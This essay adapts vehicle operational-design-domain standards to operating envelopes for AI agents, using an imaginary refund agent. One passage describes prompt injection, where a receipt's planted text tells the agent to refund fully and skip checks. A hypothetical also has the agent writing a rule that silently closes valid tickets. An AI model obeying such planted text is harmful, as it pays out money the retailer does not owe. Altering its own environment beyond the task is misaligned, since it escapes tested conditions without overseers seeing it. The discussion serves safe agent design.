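# Operational design domain standards for automated vehicles as templates for AI agent operating envelopes

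## What an operational design domain is, and why one might be written for a software agent

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. For a vehicle, these include the roads, weather, hours and traffic. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, gives the usual definition of an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or some feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". SAE, a standards body for vehicle and aerospace engineers, gives the example of a vehicle designed to drive only inside a military base, only by day and at no more than 25 mph. A feature has a single ODD, however many variables it includes, and works as designed only when every variable meets its criterion, so that vehicle would be outside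 its ODD one street beyond the base, even at noon and 20 mph.

J3016 also defines the levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems (ADS), meaning hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, the system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled human could, so ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) treats the Level 5 domain as unlimited and applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4.

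A buyer learns little from the level alone. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, and SAE International points out that a Level 3 car for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. An accurate description needs both the level (who does the driving) and the ODD (where and when). Similarly, a claim that office software is "fully autonomous" is incomplete without the conditions under which it can operate that way.

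### Three domains on one road

Another of SAE's examples is a driverless truck that collects parts at a fenced-off sea port and delivers them, along a fixed route, to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its ODD consists of the port, the roads on that route, and daytime. If the haulage firm wants deliveries until 10 p.m. in both June and December, those hours are part of the target operational domain (TOD), the conditions in which a system will be deployed, whether or not anybody designed for them. The current operational domain (COD) is the conditions around the truck at a given moment, such as fading light 18 miles into the route on a December afternoon.

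Before deployment, someone must work out $\text{TOD} \setminus \text{ODD}$, the part of the target domain that the design does not cover. Here that is the hours of darkness, so the firm must shorten its day, pay for a wider design, or plan for what the truck does at dusk. During the trip, the truck's monitoring must repeatedly check whether $\text{COD} \subseteq \text{ODD}$ still holds.

ISO is inconsistent about whether the target operational domain (TOD) or the operational design domain (ODD) should be larger. In one clause of the standard, it first says the TOD is "often" a superset of the ODD, a few lines later expects the ODD of any system operating in the TOD to be a superset of it, and then says either can be the superset. The most charitable reading is that the drafters conflated a requirement with a fact. A purchaser should demand an ODD that covers the TOD, but no ODD fully does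 because, as ISO concedes in the same clause, a written definition will never be exhaustive enough to cover everything that happens in a real place.

Other sources confuse the terms more thoroughly. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), a glossary entry from a European project on automated mobility, lists "current operational domain" and "target operational domain" as synonyms of ODD. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) attributes the confusion to the lack of a base term, "operational domain", for a set of operating conditions considered apart from any particular system's design. ISO's 2023 text does define that term, but the definition evidently hasn't spread widely. The confusion matters because someone who treats the target domain and the design domain as the same thing cannot describe the problem the truck has in December.

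### Who writes one, and since when

For some years, there was hardly any agreement on what the term ODD covered. The first version of J3016, from 2014, instead used "driving mode", a term SAE International later rejected as imprecise. Even in 2021, SAE described operating conditions in less detail than the roles of human and machine, explaining that possible domains vary too widely.

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), the first standard taxonomy, arranges driving conditions into a tree of named attributes. An attribute is one property of the operating conditions, such as rainfall, with the values it may take. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the taxonomy in August 2020 as PAS 1883, with sponsorship from a government centre for automated vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that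 BSI produces quickly to meet an immediate need in industry, and it is not a full British Standard.

ISO 34503, published in August 2023, built on the British taxonomy in PAS 1883 and added a format for writing the definition down, which PAS 1883 had left out of scope. That format is for human readers, while OpenODD, from the German standards body ASAM, is for machines. Siddartha Khastgir, the University of Warwick engineer who wrote PAS 1883, also submitted the proposal for ASAM's project. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0 on 3 April 2025, three weeks after a revised PAS 1883 came out. In the revision, BSI (2025) removed whatever the ISO standard had superseded and turned the document into a guide to applying that standard, so a citation of PAS 1883 without a year is now ambiguous.

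The standards have changed who writes the ODD. Under the 2020 text, the stakeholders develop and agree the definition, alone or in consultation. Khastgir mentions a city council that writes an ODD into its procurement papers for an automated transport service, and a manufacturer that writes one to explain what its system can and cannot do and to build the safety case, the structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. ISO gives the job to the developer, who should then compare the ODD with the stakeholders' requirements before deployment. ISO still uses the city council as an example, but it fits badly because, in ISO's own vocabulary, what a council puts into a tender looks more like a TOD.

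Testers use the finished definition to sort scenarios into those inside the domain, at its boundary and beyond it, and ISO wants tests in all three. Insurers and regulators can read it to find out what a vehicle is for. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, wrote its own lexicon largely to give manufacturers a common framework for explaining the ODDs of their driverless fleets to public agencies and the public.

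### Software agents and the place where a call can be stopped

A software agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as databases, shells, browsers and payment services. The model only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names one tool and supplies the values the tool needs. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model then writes another call or a final answer. *Policy integration*, developer documentation from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives an example of a call that names a refund tool and supplies the order number 12346, an amount of 750 and the reason "Defective product".

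Other software can inspect such a call after the model writes it and before it is executed. The enforcement point is the place outside the model where this software checks a proposed action and can block it. In AWS's AgentCore, a gateway between the agent and its remote tools blocks every call by default and allows only those that a written policy permits. AWS recommends this because the model cannot circumvent a check that lies outside it. That seems right for calls that pass through the gateway, and AWS claims no more than that. However, an agent that has a shell and the password to the payments database can reach the database without going through the gateway.

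An imaginary online retailer has a customer-service agent with tools to read tickets, look up orders, issue refunds and send e-mail. Customers write the tickets, so much of what the model reads comes from strangers, a few of whom want money they are not owed. Support staff handle whatever the agent passes on. The agent may refund up to and including 200 pounds at a time, and a member of staff decides on anything larger.

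The words "up to and including" matter because they specify that the limit itself is allowed. *Understanding Cedar policies*, AWS's introduction to the language in which AgentCore policies are written, states a limit of 500 dollars or less, but the policy meant to enforce it tests for amounts below 500. Under that policy, the agent would pay nothing to a customer owed exactly 500 dollars.

The three road domains also apply to the retailer's agent, at least in general terms. If the developers built and tested the agent on tickets in English, each about a single order paid for by card, those conditions are its ODD. The TOD is the retailer's real inbox, which includes complaints in Polish, gift vouchers, single messages about three orders, and occasional messages with planted text that instructs the agent to pay. The COD is the ticket now open, the order record behind it, and whether the payment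 service is working.

### Competence and permission

That ODD deliberately leaves out the 200 pounds because the figure is a permission, meaning it concerns what somebody with authority allows the system to do. An ODD describes where developers have designed a system to work and have shown that it does.

The word "shown" goes further than SAE's definition, which covers only the conditions a system is designed for. SAE also states that J3016 imposes no requirements. The demand for evidence comes from later standards and the safety case. PAS 1883 requires developers to demonstrate test procedures for the attributes they have defined, and ISO expects a definition to be testable. Without such evidence, an ODD is only a statement of intent, which is easy to write for an agent.

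An automated car can be competent to drive itself somewhere without being permitted to. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that the United Nations rules for Level 3 now extend to 130 km/h with automated lane changes, but that each country has to bring them into national law before anyone may use such a system there. Only a few have, among them Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic. When a car leaves Germany for a country without such a law, its Level 3 system may no longer be used, even though it is just as competent as before, assuming the motorway beyond looks much the same. Permission can also extend beyond competence, as when someone who got their driving licence last week is allowed to drive on an icy motorway at night.

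The refund agent can go wrong in the same two ways. A customer writes in Polish to ask for a different size, and the agent misreads the request and refunds 40 pounds. The gateway allows the refund because the order number is valid and the amount is well under the limit. A thousand such mistakes would cost 40,000 pounds without breaching policy, because a cap on each refund limits the size of an error but not how often errors occur. The agent may also try to refund 750 pounds for a plainly defective appliance. Even if an experienced employee would make the same decision, the gateway should stop the refund because the retailer wants a person to answer for sums of that size.

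AWS says agents need policies because they may misinterpret business rules or act outside their intended authority. A gateway handles the second problem well, but it catches a misinterpretation only when the mistake shows in the call itself, such as a refund of 4,000 pounds instead of 40. It can't check the language of the ticket, because the call doesn't include it.

Real ODDs don't follow this distinction strictly. SAE International says in a footnote that a manufacturer may also set the domain for business reasons, such as revenue potential or risk management. S&P Global links the narrow domains of the Level 3 systems from Mercedes-Benz and BMW to liability, which falls on the manufacturer while the system drives. ISO includes legal compliance among the uses of an ODD definition. The University of Warwick's *Autonomous vehicle safety standard concept enables tests needed to be road ready*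 promotes the OpenODD concept as a way for manufacturers and authorities to find out whether a vehicle "is allowed to drive within the authority's area". So a limit in a published ODD may reflect what the system can do or how much legal risk the manufacturer will accept, and an outsider often cannot tell which. For an agent, it would be worth recording the reason beside each limit, because a manager can raise the 200-pound limit by signing off on it, while adding Polish requires tests.

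Products such as AgentCore can already check an agent's permissions, and in AWS's refund example the conditions are who is asking and for how much. The case for writing something like an ODD for a software agent is that these products do not describe the circumstances in which the agent does its job well. The vehicle standards have a long, carefully ordered vocabulary for circumstances, but both PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 leave test procedures and detailed monitoring requirements out of scope. An operating envelope, the stated conditions and limits within which an agent should act, would need both a description of circumstances and a working check.

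It is far from obvious that roads are a good model for the missing half. Some tickets are written to get money out of the agent, whereas rain has no intent behind it. Much of what matters to the agent also depends on the meaning of a text, which no instrument can measure the way a rain gauge measures rain. But the standards can be adopted in part, because they consist of separable structural choices: a division of conditions into top-level classes, a hierarchy below them, rules for inclusion and exclusion, limits that depend on one another, attributes that instruments can measure, a machine-readable form, and some provision for the boundary and for enforcement. Some of these may suit tickets and refunds as well as they suit motorways, and others may depend on facts about roads that don't hold for any inbox.

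## The attribute trees of PAS 1883, ISO 34503 and the industry schemes

In the 2020 edition of PAS 1883, Khastgir presents the tree of driving conditions as a minimum taxonomy that users may extend. Its top-level classes are scenery (everything that does not move), environmental conditions (the weather and the atmosphere), and dynamic elements (everything that moves). Each class divides into narrower attributes, and each branch ends in either a kind of thing, such as a mini-roundabout, or a quantity with a unit, such as wind speed.

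### Scenery, down to the potholes

Scenery has six branches. Zones are areas where the rules or surroundings are unusual, such as a school zone, a geo-fenced area (one with a boundary drawn on a map) or a street where tall buildings block the positioning signal. Junctions are divided into five kinds of roundabout, each with or without signals, and five kinds of intersection. Special structures include bridges, tunnels, toll plazas and rail crossings. Fixed road structures include buildings, street lights, bollards and vegetation, and temporary ones include road works and detours.

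The remaining branch, the drivable area, is the largest. It is not called "road" because some slow shuttles run on footpaths. The drivable area has six parts: type (from motorways to parking), geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface. The surface type is loose (gravel, sand), segmented (cobblestones, concrete slabs) or uniform (asphalt). Surface features are kinds of damage: cracks, potholes, ruts and swells. Surface conditions are ice, flooding, mirage, snow, standing water, wetness, and contamination by leaves, oil, mud or rocks. A pothole is at the fifth level of the tree, under scenery, drivable area, surface and surface features.

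Much of the tree's value is in reminding developers of conditions they might overlook. Few would think of mirages, for example, but Khastgir includes them because reflections off the road can affect a vehicle's sensors. Developers who work through the list have to decide whether their system can handle them.

The list is inconsistent in places. It gives seven main types of drivable area, although its stated total is five. It also classifies refuse collection as a temporary road structure, which places the refuse lorry, or at least its effect on the street, among things that do not move.

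The branches overlap. Snow in the air is classed as an environmental condition and snow on the ground as scenery. Street lights are fixed road structures, but their light is artificial illumination, which falls under environmental conditions. Temporary signs appear under both drivable area signs and temporary road structures. Some of this duplication is useful, because a road can be wet when it isn't raining, either from earlier rain or from a burst water main. But it also means the attributes are not independent, and a developer can easily write a limit in one branch that is inconsistent with an entry in another.

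### Mobile coverage as weather, speed as a condition

Environmental conditions have four branches: weather, particulates, illumination and connectivity. Weather covers wind, rain and snowfall. Fog counts as a particulate, along with smoke, dust, sea spray and volcanic ash, because they all block the sensors. Illumination covers daylight and the position of the sun, night, cloud and artificial light. The 2020 tree has an attribute for ice on the road but none for temperature. A note after the section on illumination lists temperature as something users may take into account, along with humidity, hail, freezing rain and solar flares.

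PAS 1883 also lists connectivity under environmental conditions, although a 4G signal does not fit its definition of them as "weather and other atmospheric conditions". Connectivity covers communication with other vehicles and roadside infrastructure, and satellite positioning such as GPS. A developer has to classify it only if the vehicle needs a connection to drive safely.

There is still some case for placing connectivity among the environmental conditions. Like fog, a wireless signal surrounds the vehicle and varies from street to street, and it can fail without any visible cause. Weather also affects communication systems directly. On the other hand, people build and repair the masts, and the most common local causes of a lost signal, such as tall buildings, belong to scenery. Connectivity also has a role that weather does not. Khastgir points out that some vehicles use it to learn the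 values of other attributes from sensors mounted elsewhere. A vehicle that gets its rainfall readings from a roadside station loses them when the signal drops.

Dynamic elements consist of traffic and the subject vehicle, which is the automated vehicle. Developers describe traffic, which includes parked cars, by its density, volume and flow rate, the types of road user in it (including animals), and whether ambulances or police cars are present.

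The subject vehicle's own speed is also an attribute of the ODD, which is probably the most debatable placement in the tree. A vehicle controls its speed but not conditions such as rain, so a speed cap looks more like an instruction than a description of the surroundings. The tree also lets users add predefined routes, or abilities such as changing lanes and turning left, which are even further from descriptions of the surroundings.

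The case for including speed is that competence depends on it. A camera that picks out a pedestrian 40 metres away may be good enough at 20 mph but not at 60, so a claim about the camera means little without a speed. Speed is also the one attribute that the vehicle can change at will. If it starts to rain, the vehicle can slow down until it is again within the conditions its developers intended. Khastgir suggests that listing the vehicle's abilities may help to define such a reduced mode of operation. The refund agent's 200-pound limit raises the same question, because the agent decides the size of a refund, which is not a property of the ticket.

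The tree has no branch for the time of day, even though the definition of an ODD that PAS 1883 takes from SAE mentions time-of-day restrictions. The omission makes some sense, because the truck from the sea port drives in different light at 6 p.m. in June than at 6 p.m. in December, and illumination describes its conditions better than the time does. Traffic density likewise covers rush hour. But an operator who promises a service from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. has to add an attribute for those hours.

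### Equal importance, and rules for adding to the tree

PAS 1883 states that all attributes have equal importance, and ISO 34503 repeats it. This most likely means that the tree carries no weights, so perfect asphalt does not make up for a blizzard. It can't mean that the attributes are equally difficult or dangerous, because Khastgir notes that environmental conditions tend to be among the biggest obstacles to deployment. Treating attributes equally is a sensible way to decide whether a vehicle is inside its domain, but it doesn't help a test engineer decide whether to spend a limited budget on scenarios with cyclists or with volcanic ash.

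Users may extend the tree where it fails to describe their surroundings, as long as their additions don't conflict with existing attributes. ISO 34503 also requires anyone who adds an attribute to put it at the right level and in the right group, justify it, and say how to measure it objectively. They may also insert layers between a parent and its children to group attributes better.

Suppose an airport runs automated baggage tractors and wants an attribute for jet blast, the exhaust behind an aircraft's engines. Jet blast is moving air, so the attribute could go under wind. It also comes from a traffic participant, so it could go under dynamic elements, or the airport could mark the stands where it occurs as zones. Under ISO's rule, the attribute must go in the correct place, but there is little beyond the class definitions to identify that place. Two airports could put it in different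 parts of their trees, each with a reasonable justification.

ISO 34503 partly addresses a related problem, which is that regions name road types differently. Users must define any regional terms so that readers can map them onto the standard ones. The 2020 PAS 1883 tree was partly specific to Britain, since it listed A-roads and B-roads as types of drivable area. ISO 34503 dropped those labels and listed highways and interstates alongside motorways.

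ISO also made the lower part of the tree less binding. In PAS 1883:2020, nearly every list is a requirement ("shall"). ISO 34503 still requires the three top classes and the six branches of scenery, but it mostly just recommends ("should") the subdivisions of zones and of the drivable area. Someone who claims to follow ISO 34503 therefore commits to the upper levels but not necessarily to the details below, where most of the useful information is.

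### What ISO changed

Most of ISO's changes to zones and the drivable area are additions. Zones now include ports, freight distribution centres and areas with overhead wires. Lane attributes now include speed limit and usage, but no longer include the number of lanes. Users may classify signs by their language, and snowbanks can form the edge of the drivable area.

PAS 1883:2020 counted traffic lights as scenery without explaining how something that changes every minute fits in a class of fixed things. ISO 34503 explains that "non-movable" elements need not be static, as long as they stay in the same place. A bridge that opens for ships is therefore scenery even though its state changes. By the same reasoning, so is a road whose traffic flows in a different direction in the evening.

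ISO's reading settles the classification, but it also means that some scenery needs monitoring during the trip, because a map does not show whether a bridge is open. A reader of the 2020 text might have assumed that a developer could check scenery once, from a map, before the vehicle leaves the depot.

ISO 34503 doesn't keep strictly to its own criterion either. Its zones include mobile work zones, and its signs include a category for movable ones. A work zone that moves along a motorway behind a resurfacing machine has no fixed location, but most people would look for it among the road attributes rather than the traffic ones.

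Environmental conditions changed in a different way. The draft that ISO circulated for voting in July 2022 defined them as weather and other atmospheric conditions, as well as connectivity, which at least removed the mismatch in the 2020 text. The final standard adds "other conditions of the environment which are not defined as scenery elements" to the definition, so the class now includes whatever fits nowhere else. This is useful in a tree that people are supposed to extend, because every condition has a place, but readers can no longer infer much about a condition from its membership in the class.

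The wording is also careless. It excludes scenery but not dynamic elements, so on a literal reading a passing cyclist is an environmental condition. ISO presumably meant to exclude both. A few pages later, where the standard sets out the three classes, it describes environmental conditions as weather, atmosphere and connectivity, and omits the catch-all.

ISO 34503 adds air temperature, and its contents list has "ambient air temperature" as a heading under weather, ahead of wind, rainfall and snowfall. In the contents list of the 2022 draft, "outside air temperature" was a separate heading at the same level as weather. The move, made in the intervening year, is a small example of how much discretion there is in arranging such a tree. The remaining headings for environmental conditions and dynamic elements closely follow the 2020 branches, though the headings alone don't show whether the leaves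 below them are the same.

The title of Annex A of ISO 34503 introduces "operational design conditions", a wider set that adds aspects internal to the vehicle to the ODD. A car on a dry, empty road at noon may satisfy every limit on its surroundings and still be unfit to drive because mud covers its main camera. The annex is informative, so it imposes no requirements. ISO refers to it elsewhere for constraints on the system "apart from the ODD". The 2020 text addressed such problems only in a note, which gives an internal system fault as one reason for operating in a reduced mode.

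### What PAS 1883 is for now

According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), the 2025 edition of PAS 1883 is now a guide to the ISO standard, with a longer explanation of the grammar and more examples. The scope on the public consultation page for the draft, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall over space and time. It also lists the format of an ODD both among the things the document covers and among those it does not. The exclusion is probably left over from the 2020 edition, which did not cover the format.

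The new edition also adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and pedestrians. BSI calls these extensions to the ISO taxonomy, so it now applies the extension rule to the successor of its own original tree. A developer in Britain who wants the full current vocabulary needs both the new edition and the ISO standard.

### Schemes from the United States and Germany

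The lexicon that the AVSC published in April 2020, four months before PAS 1883, instead recommends working from the bottom up. The AVSC rejected descriptions by type of road ("minor arterials and collector roads") because highway authorities apply those labels subjectively and inconsistently, and because a label leaves out most of what matters about a particular street. The work begins "right at the road network", as an AVSC representative says in Mobility Engineering's *New Best Practice Establishes Commonly Defined Terms, Conceptual Framework for ADS ODD*. A developer first maps the roads on which the vehicles will run and records their features, including signs, surface, local weather and mobile coverage. The developer then tests the system on those roads to find what it should avoid, and finally writes a narrative of where and when it can drive.

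This suits a taxi fleet in one city, where engineers can inspect every junction, much better than a privately owned car, whose buyer may want to drive on any motorway in the country. A map of routes also leaves many conditions implicit. The AVSC allows a developer to include a route without listing the school and hospital zones along it, on the understanding that the vehicle can handle them. That is convenient for the developer, but a reader who doesn't know the town won't know whether the route passes a school. Khastgir's tree can also express a mapped area, as a geo-fenced zone, and developers will probably want both the map and the list of conditions.

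The AVSC's vocabulary has seven groups: weather, road surface conditions, roadway infrastructure, operational constraints, road users, non-static roadside objects, and connectivity. Its definitions of operational constraints and zones draw on a framework that Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka wrote in 2018 for NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. That framework has six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions, and zones. The AVSC kept connectivity as a separate group but put zones under operational constraints, alongside rush hour and hours of service.

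PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated driving, arranged similar material in six layers: the road, traffic infrastructure, temporary changes to those two, movable objects, the environment, and digital information. The layers describe test scenarios, which, unlike an ODD, also contain events and behaviour, such as a van pulling out. The parts that describe the surroundings translate fairly simply into ODD attributes. The first three layers correspond roughly to scenery, the fourth to dynamic elements, and the fifth to environmental conditions, excluding connectivity.

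Connectivity is a top-level category in the NHTSA, AVSC and PEGASUS schemes, while PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 group it with weather. This suggests that PAS 1883 prioritises having only three top-level classes over placing every attribute where it naturally fits, though it doesn't prove the classification wrong.

SAE International has planned its own taxonomy, J3259. Straub's *SAE J3259-Taxonomy and Definition of Operational Design Domain (ODD)* announces a talk on its motivation, goals and draft framework, and calls J3259 a "new work item". The announcement gives the date as Monday 18 July, which fits 2022. There is no sign that SAE has published the standard since, so it is safest to treat it as unfinished. The AVSC had hoped to see its concepts in SAE's standards, and Straub was then a vice president at the SAE affiliate that runs the AVSC, so J3259 may have been the intended way to get them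 there. For now, developers who want a published international standard for the taxonomy can use ISO 34503.

### One street in two schemes

An automated delivery van passes a primary school at 8.20 on a weekday morning. The road is still wet from a shower that has just ended. Parked cars line the kerb and traffic is heavy. The van is travelling at 18 mph and has lost its mobile connection. The table shows where each of these facts belongs in PAS 1883, the British attribute tree of 2020, and in the American lexicon of the same year.

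| Fact | Khastgir (PAS 1883) | AVSC |
|---|---|---|
| Wet asphalt | Scenery, under drivable area surface | Road surface conditions |
| School zone | Scenery, under zones | Operational constraints |
| Parked cars | Dynamic elements, under traffic | Roadway infrastructure, as on-street parking |
| Lost mobile connection | Environmental conditions | Connectivity |
| Morning rush hour | Dynamic elements, as traffic density | Operational constraints |
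| The van's own speed | Dynamic elements, under subject vehicle | No group |

Both columns are correct, and the parked cars best show how the approaches differ. PAS 1883 treats a parked car as something that can move, while the AVSC treats on-street parking as a feature of the street that hides pedestrians and leads to suddenly opened doors. The van's speed has no group in the AVSC lexicon because vehicle behaviour is outside its scope. Critics of where PAS 1883 places speed would presumably exclude it too.

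The difference in grouping hardly matters when a developer fills in every leaf separately, because "wet road: yes" means the same thing anywhere on the form. It matters when a developer claims a whole class at once, which PAS 1883 allows, because the claim then covers everything under that class. A developer who declares all scenery to be inside the domain, perhaps thinking of bridges and roundabouts, also claims that the van can drive on ice and through floods, because both are conditions of the drivable area surface. A developer who claims all environmental conditions after successful tests in rain and fog also claims that the van can drive without a connection, because PAS 1883 puts connectivity in that class. The AVSC groups ice separately from roadway infrastructure and connectivity separately from weather, so the same two claims would cover much less under its scheme.

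## Scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements in a software agent's surroundings

A developer can claim a whole class of conditions at once, so the test for assigning conditions to classes matters. In PAS 1883, the test is whether a thing can move. Khastgir defines dynamic elements more specifically as those that can move within the timeframe of the driving task. That task ranges from split-second steering corrections to choosing when to overtake, but excludes planning the trip, so the timeframe is seconds or minutes. On that timescale, a parked car is dynamic, while road works are scenery even though they may disappear within a month.

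Environmental conditions don't have to pass that test. They affect everything in an area at once, and they vary so much over time and distance that, as Khastgir notes, ordinary weather reports need some interpretation before they apply to a vehicle.

Nothing in an order database has a position, so a software version of the test needs a substitute for movement. The nearest substitute is whether somebody or something other than the agent can change an item while the agent works on a single ticket, which takes perhaps a few minutes. This loses the distinction between changing state and changing place, which ISO uses to classify traffic lights as scenery. An order record also changes state without moving, but it would be odd to call it fixed when a warehouse worker can mark the parcel as returned halfway through the ticket.

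The table applies the test to the retailer's refund agent. Latency is the delay before a service responds, and a rate limit is the maximum number of calls it accepts in a given period.

| Part of the surroundings | Class | Nearest vehicle counterpart | What usually changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database (its structure) | Scenery | Road layout | The retailer's engineers |
| Payment service | Scenery | Toll plaza | A new version from the provider |
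| Ticket system | Scenery | Junctions and signs | An administrator who edits the settings |
| Latency | Environmental conditions | Weak mobile signal | Network and servers, from second to second |
| Rate limits | Environmental conditions | Speed limit | The provider's rules and the agent's own calls |
| Load | Environmental conditions | Traffic density | Everyone who uses the service |
| Time of day | Environmental conditions | Daylight | The clock |
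| Customers | Dynamic elements | Other drivers | Their own decisions |
| Support staff | Dynamic elements | Police at a junction | Their own decisions |
| Other agents | Dynamic elements | Other automated vehicles | Their instructions and what they read |
| Order records that others edit | Dynamic elements | A parked car that pulls out | Warehouse, courier or customer |

Latency fits well among environmental conditions, since Khastgir already mentions it as essential for vehicles that depend on a connection. Rate limits and load fit badly, because their road counterparts belong to other classes: speed limits to scenery and traffic density to dynamic elements. The agent also helps to cause both rate limiting and load. An agent that repeats a failed lookup fifty times may use up its own allowance, whereas a vehicle doesn't thicken the fog it drives into. Time of day matters to an agent because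 of staff hours rather than daylight, since a ticket that it hands to staff at 3 a.m. may wait until nine.

### An agent that alters its own scenery

The vehicle standards take the road network as given, whereas the tools available to a software agent depend partly on the agent's own work. An agent with a shell can write a script and then use it as a tool, change a setting, or connect itself to another service. Some tasks in *AgentGym2* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents in deliberately untidy environments, require the agent to discover new tools before it can solve the problem.

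The refund agent can't do this with its present tools, but it could if the retailer let it edit the ticket system's sorting rules to clear duplicates. Suppose it then writes a rule that closes any ticket with the same order number as an earlier one. A customer who reported a broken lamp in March writes again in April because the replacement is broken too. The rule closes the new ticket, and the agent never sees it. The developers tested the agent on an inbox without that rule, so the agent has left its ODD through its own action, and it couldn't tell this from the tickets it still receives.

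The retailer could keep the scenery fixed by forbidding such changes. That works for an agent that handles refunds, but not for a coding agent, whose job is to change the files around it. Hardly anything in a coding agent's surroundings would count as scenery.

### Text as both object and actor

A PDF receipt that a customer attaches to a ticket is scenery by the test, because nobody changes the file while the ticket is open. But if the receipt contains an instruction to refund the order in full and skip the usual checks, the model may comply, because the receipt and the retailer's instructions both reach it as text. Engineers call this prompt injection, and it gives the receipt the same effect as a hostile person in the conversation.

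Roads also have fixed objects that carry instructions, such as regulatory signs, which PAS 1883 classes as scenery. A highway authority puts up those signs and picks them from a limited catalogue, so a developer can test a car on every one. Anybody can write a receipt that a software agent reads, and it can contain any sentence, so a developer cannot test the agent on every possible receipt.

It would help to record both the form of each text (language, length, file type), which can stay with scenery, and its author, which belongs with the dynamic elements. The author is often hard to establish because a forwarded e-mail, for example, may contain the words of several people.

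A service can also change from an object into an actor. *ARE* (2025) describes a platform for simulated environments in which agents stand in for apps such as shopping or e-mail. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses that platform for a benchmark of everyday tasks on a simulated phone. In one version, the main agent loses direct access to some apps and has to message the agents that run them. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1 percent, but solved only 17.9 percent of the tasks in that version. Llama 4 Maverick, a much weaker model, scored slightly higher in that version than overall (9.2 against 7.4 percent).

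The comparison is rough because the overall score mixes several kinds of task, and newer models have since outperformed all of these. Still, if the retailer's payment provider replaced its interface with an agent, the payment service would have to move to a different class in the table even though its job stayed the same.

### No vicinity, and an interface that changes overnight

ISO defines the current operational domain (COD) as the conditions "in the immediate vicinity" of the driving system. This limits what a vehicle has to check, because a flooded road 50 miles away is irrelevant until the route leads there. Physical distance sets no such limit for the refund agent, which can use a payment service on another continent as easily as a database in the next room. The obvious substitute for vicinity is everything the agent's tools can reach, plus everyone who can write into what it reads.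 That limits the checks very little, because it includes every order on file and anyone with an e-mail address.

The agent sees very little of this at any moment. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes agents' view as "narrow, episodic windows", such as one screenshot or one tool response. ISO also describes the COD as the real-time conditions that the system is "experiencing". This description avoids the need for distance, but it is too narrow for an agent. At 10.02 the agent looks up an order and finds that the parcel is missing. At 10.03 the courier records its delivery, and at 10.04 the agent pays the refund. The agent never experienced the delivery, although the refund depended on it. A better definition for software would be the current state of whatever the next call depends on, whether or not the agent has looked at it.

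Fixed services can also change without the equivalent of a road-works sign. Suppose the payment provider releases a new version overnight that expects amounts in pence instead of pounds. A customer who is owed 40 pounds receives 40 pence, and the gateway allows it because 40 is below the limit of 200. The payment service still counts as scenery because it didn't change during any single ticket, but the previous day's tests no longer show that the agent can use it. A claim about an agent's scenery therefore needs a version number or a date, which matters far less for a claim about road features such as roundabouts.

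### Describing the whole environment instead

The best-known general account of an agent's surroundings, in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, describes an environment by properties of the whole rather than by sorting the things in it into classes. An environment is fully or partially observable, has one agent or several, and is deterministic or not. It is sequential if earlier choices affect later ones and episodic if they don't. It is also static or dynamic, discrete or continuous, and known or unknown to the agent. "Dynamic" here means that the environment can change while the agent is deliberating.

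The refund agent's surroundings are partially observable, sequential, dynamic, mostly discrete, nondeterministic and multi-agent. Russell and Norvig describe taxi driving in almost the same terms, except that it is continuous. These labels are too coarse to define an ODD because they apply equally to tickets in English and tickets in Polish. They are more useful as questions about a single attribute. For the courier's latest scan, the questions are whether the agent can see it, whether it can change while the model is working, and whether anyone gains if it is wrong.

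Whether something is static or dynamic also depends on the agent's speed. In Gaia2 (Froger et al.), the clock keeps running while the model generates text. GPT-5 at its highest setting scored 0 percent on tasks with deadlines. Without the generation delay, it scored 34.4 percent on the same tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1 to 26.7 percent. The vehicle standards can tie "movable" to the timeframe of driving because all cars drive at comparable speeds. Software agents vary more, so the same order record could be static for a refund agent that takes five seconds over a ticket and dynamic for one that takes five minutes.

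Recent taxonomies of environments for language-model agents mostly follow Russell and Norvig's approach. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys these environments using eight pairs of attributes. Four correspond to properties in Russell and Norvig's textbook: observability, determinism, discrete or continuous actions, and the number of agents. The others include whether program code or a neural network simulates the environment, and whether the agent acts in it live or researchers compare its choices with recordings. No pair separates static from dynamic environments, which is surprising given how much difference the clock made in Gaia2.

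*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides an environment into what the agent observes, what it can do, how it earns reward, and how an episode is structured. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) lists "adversarial concealment" as one reason an agent may lack information, which would cover a customer who hides that a parcel arrived. All of these schemes help people build or compare training and test environments, but they would give an operator who wants to state where an agent may be used little more than a checklist.

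### Ryan and McDermid's objection

All these schemes assume that categories chosen by people match the variations that make a system fail. Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* disputes this for machine learning. Engineers can state a temperature range for a physical component, build it to work in that range, and fit a sensor that detects when the range is exceeded. A human operator also understands the surroundings much as the designers do and can step in. A learned component works on arrays of numbers. Its real operating domain is the set of inputs it handles well, which may have gaps that no person would think to describe.

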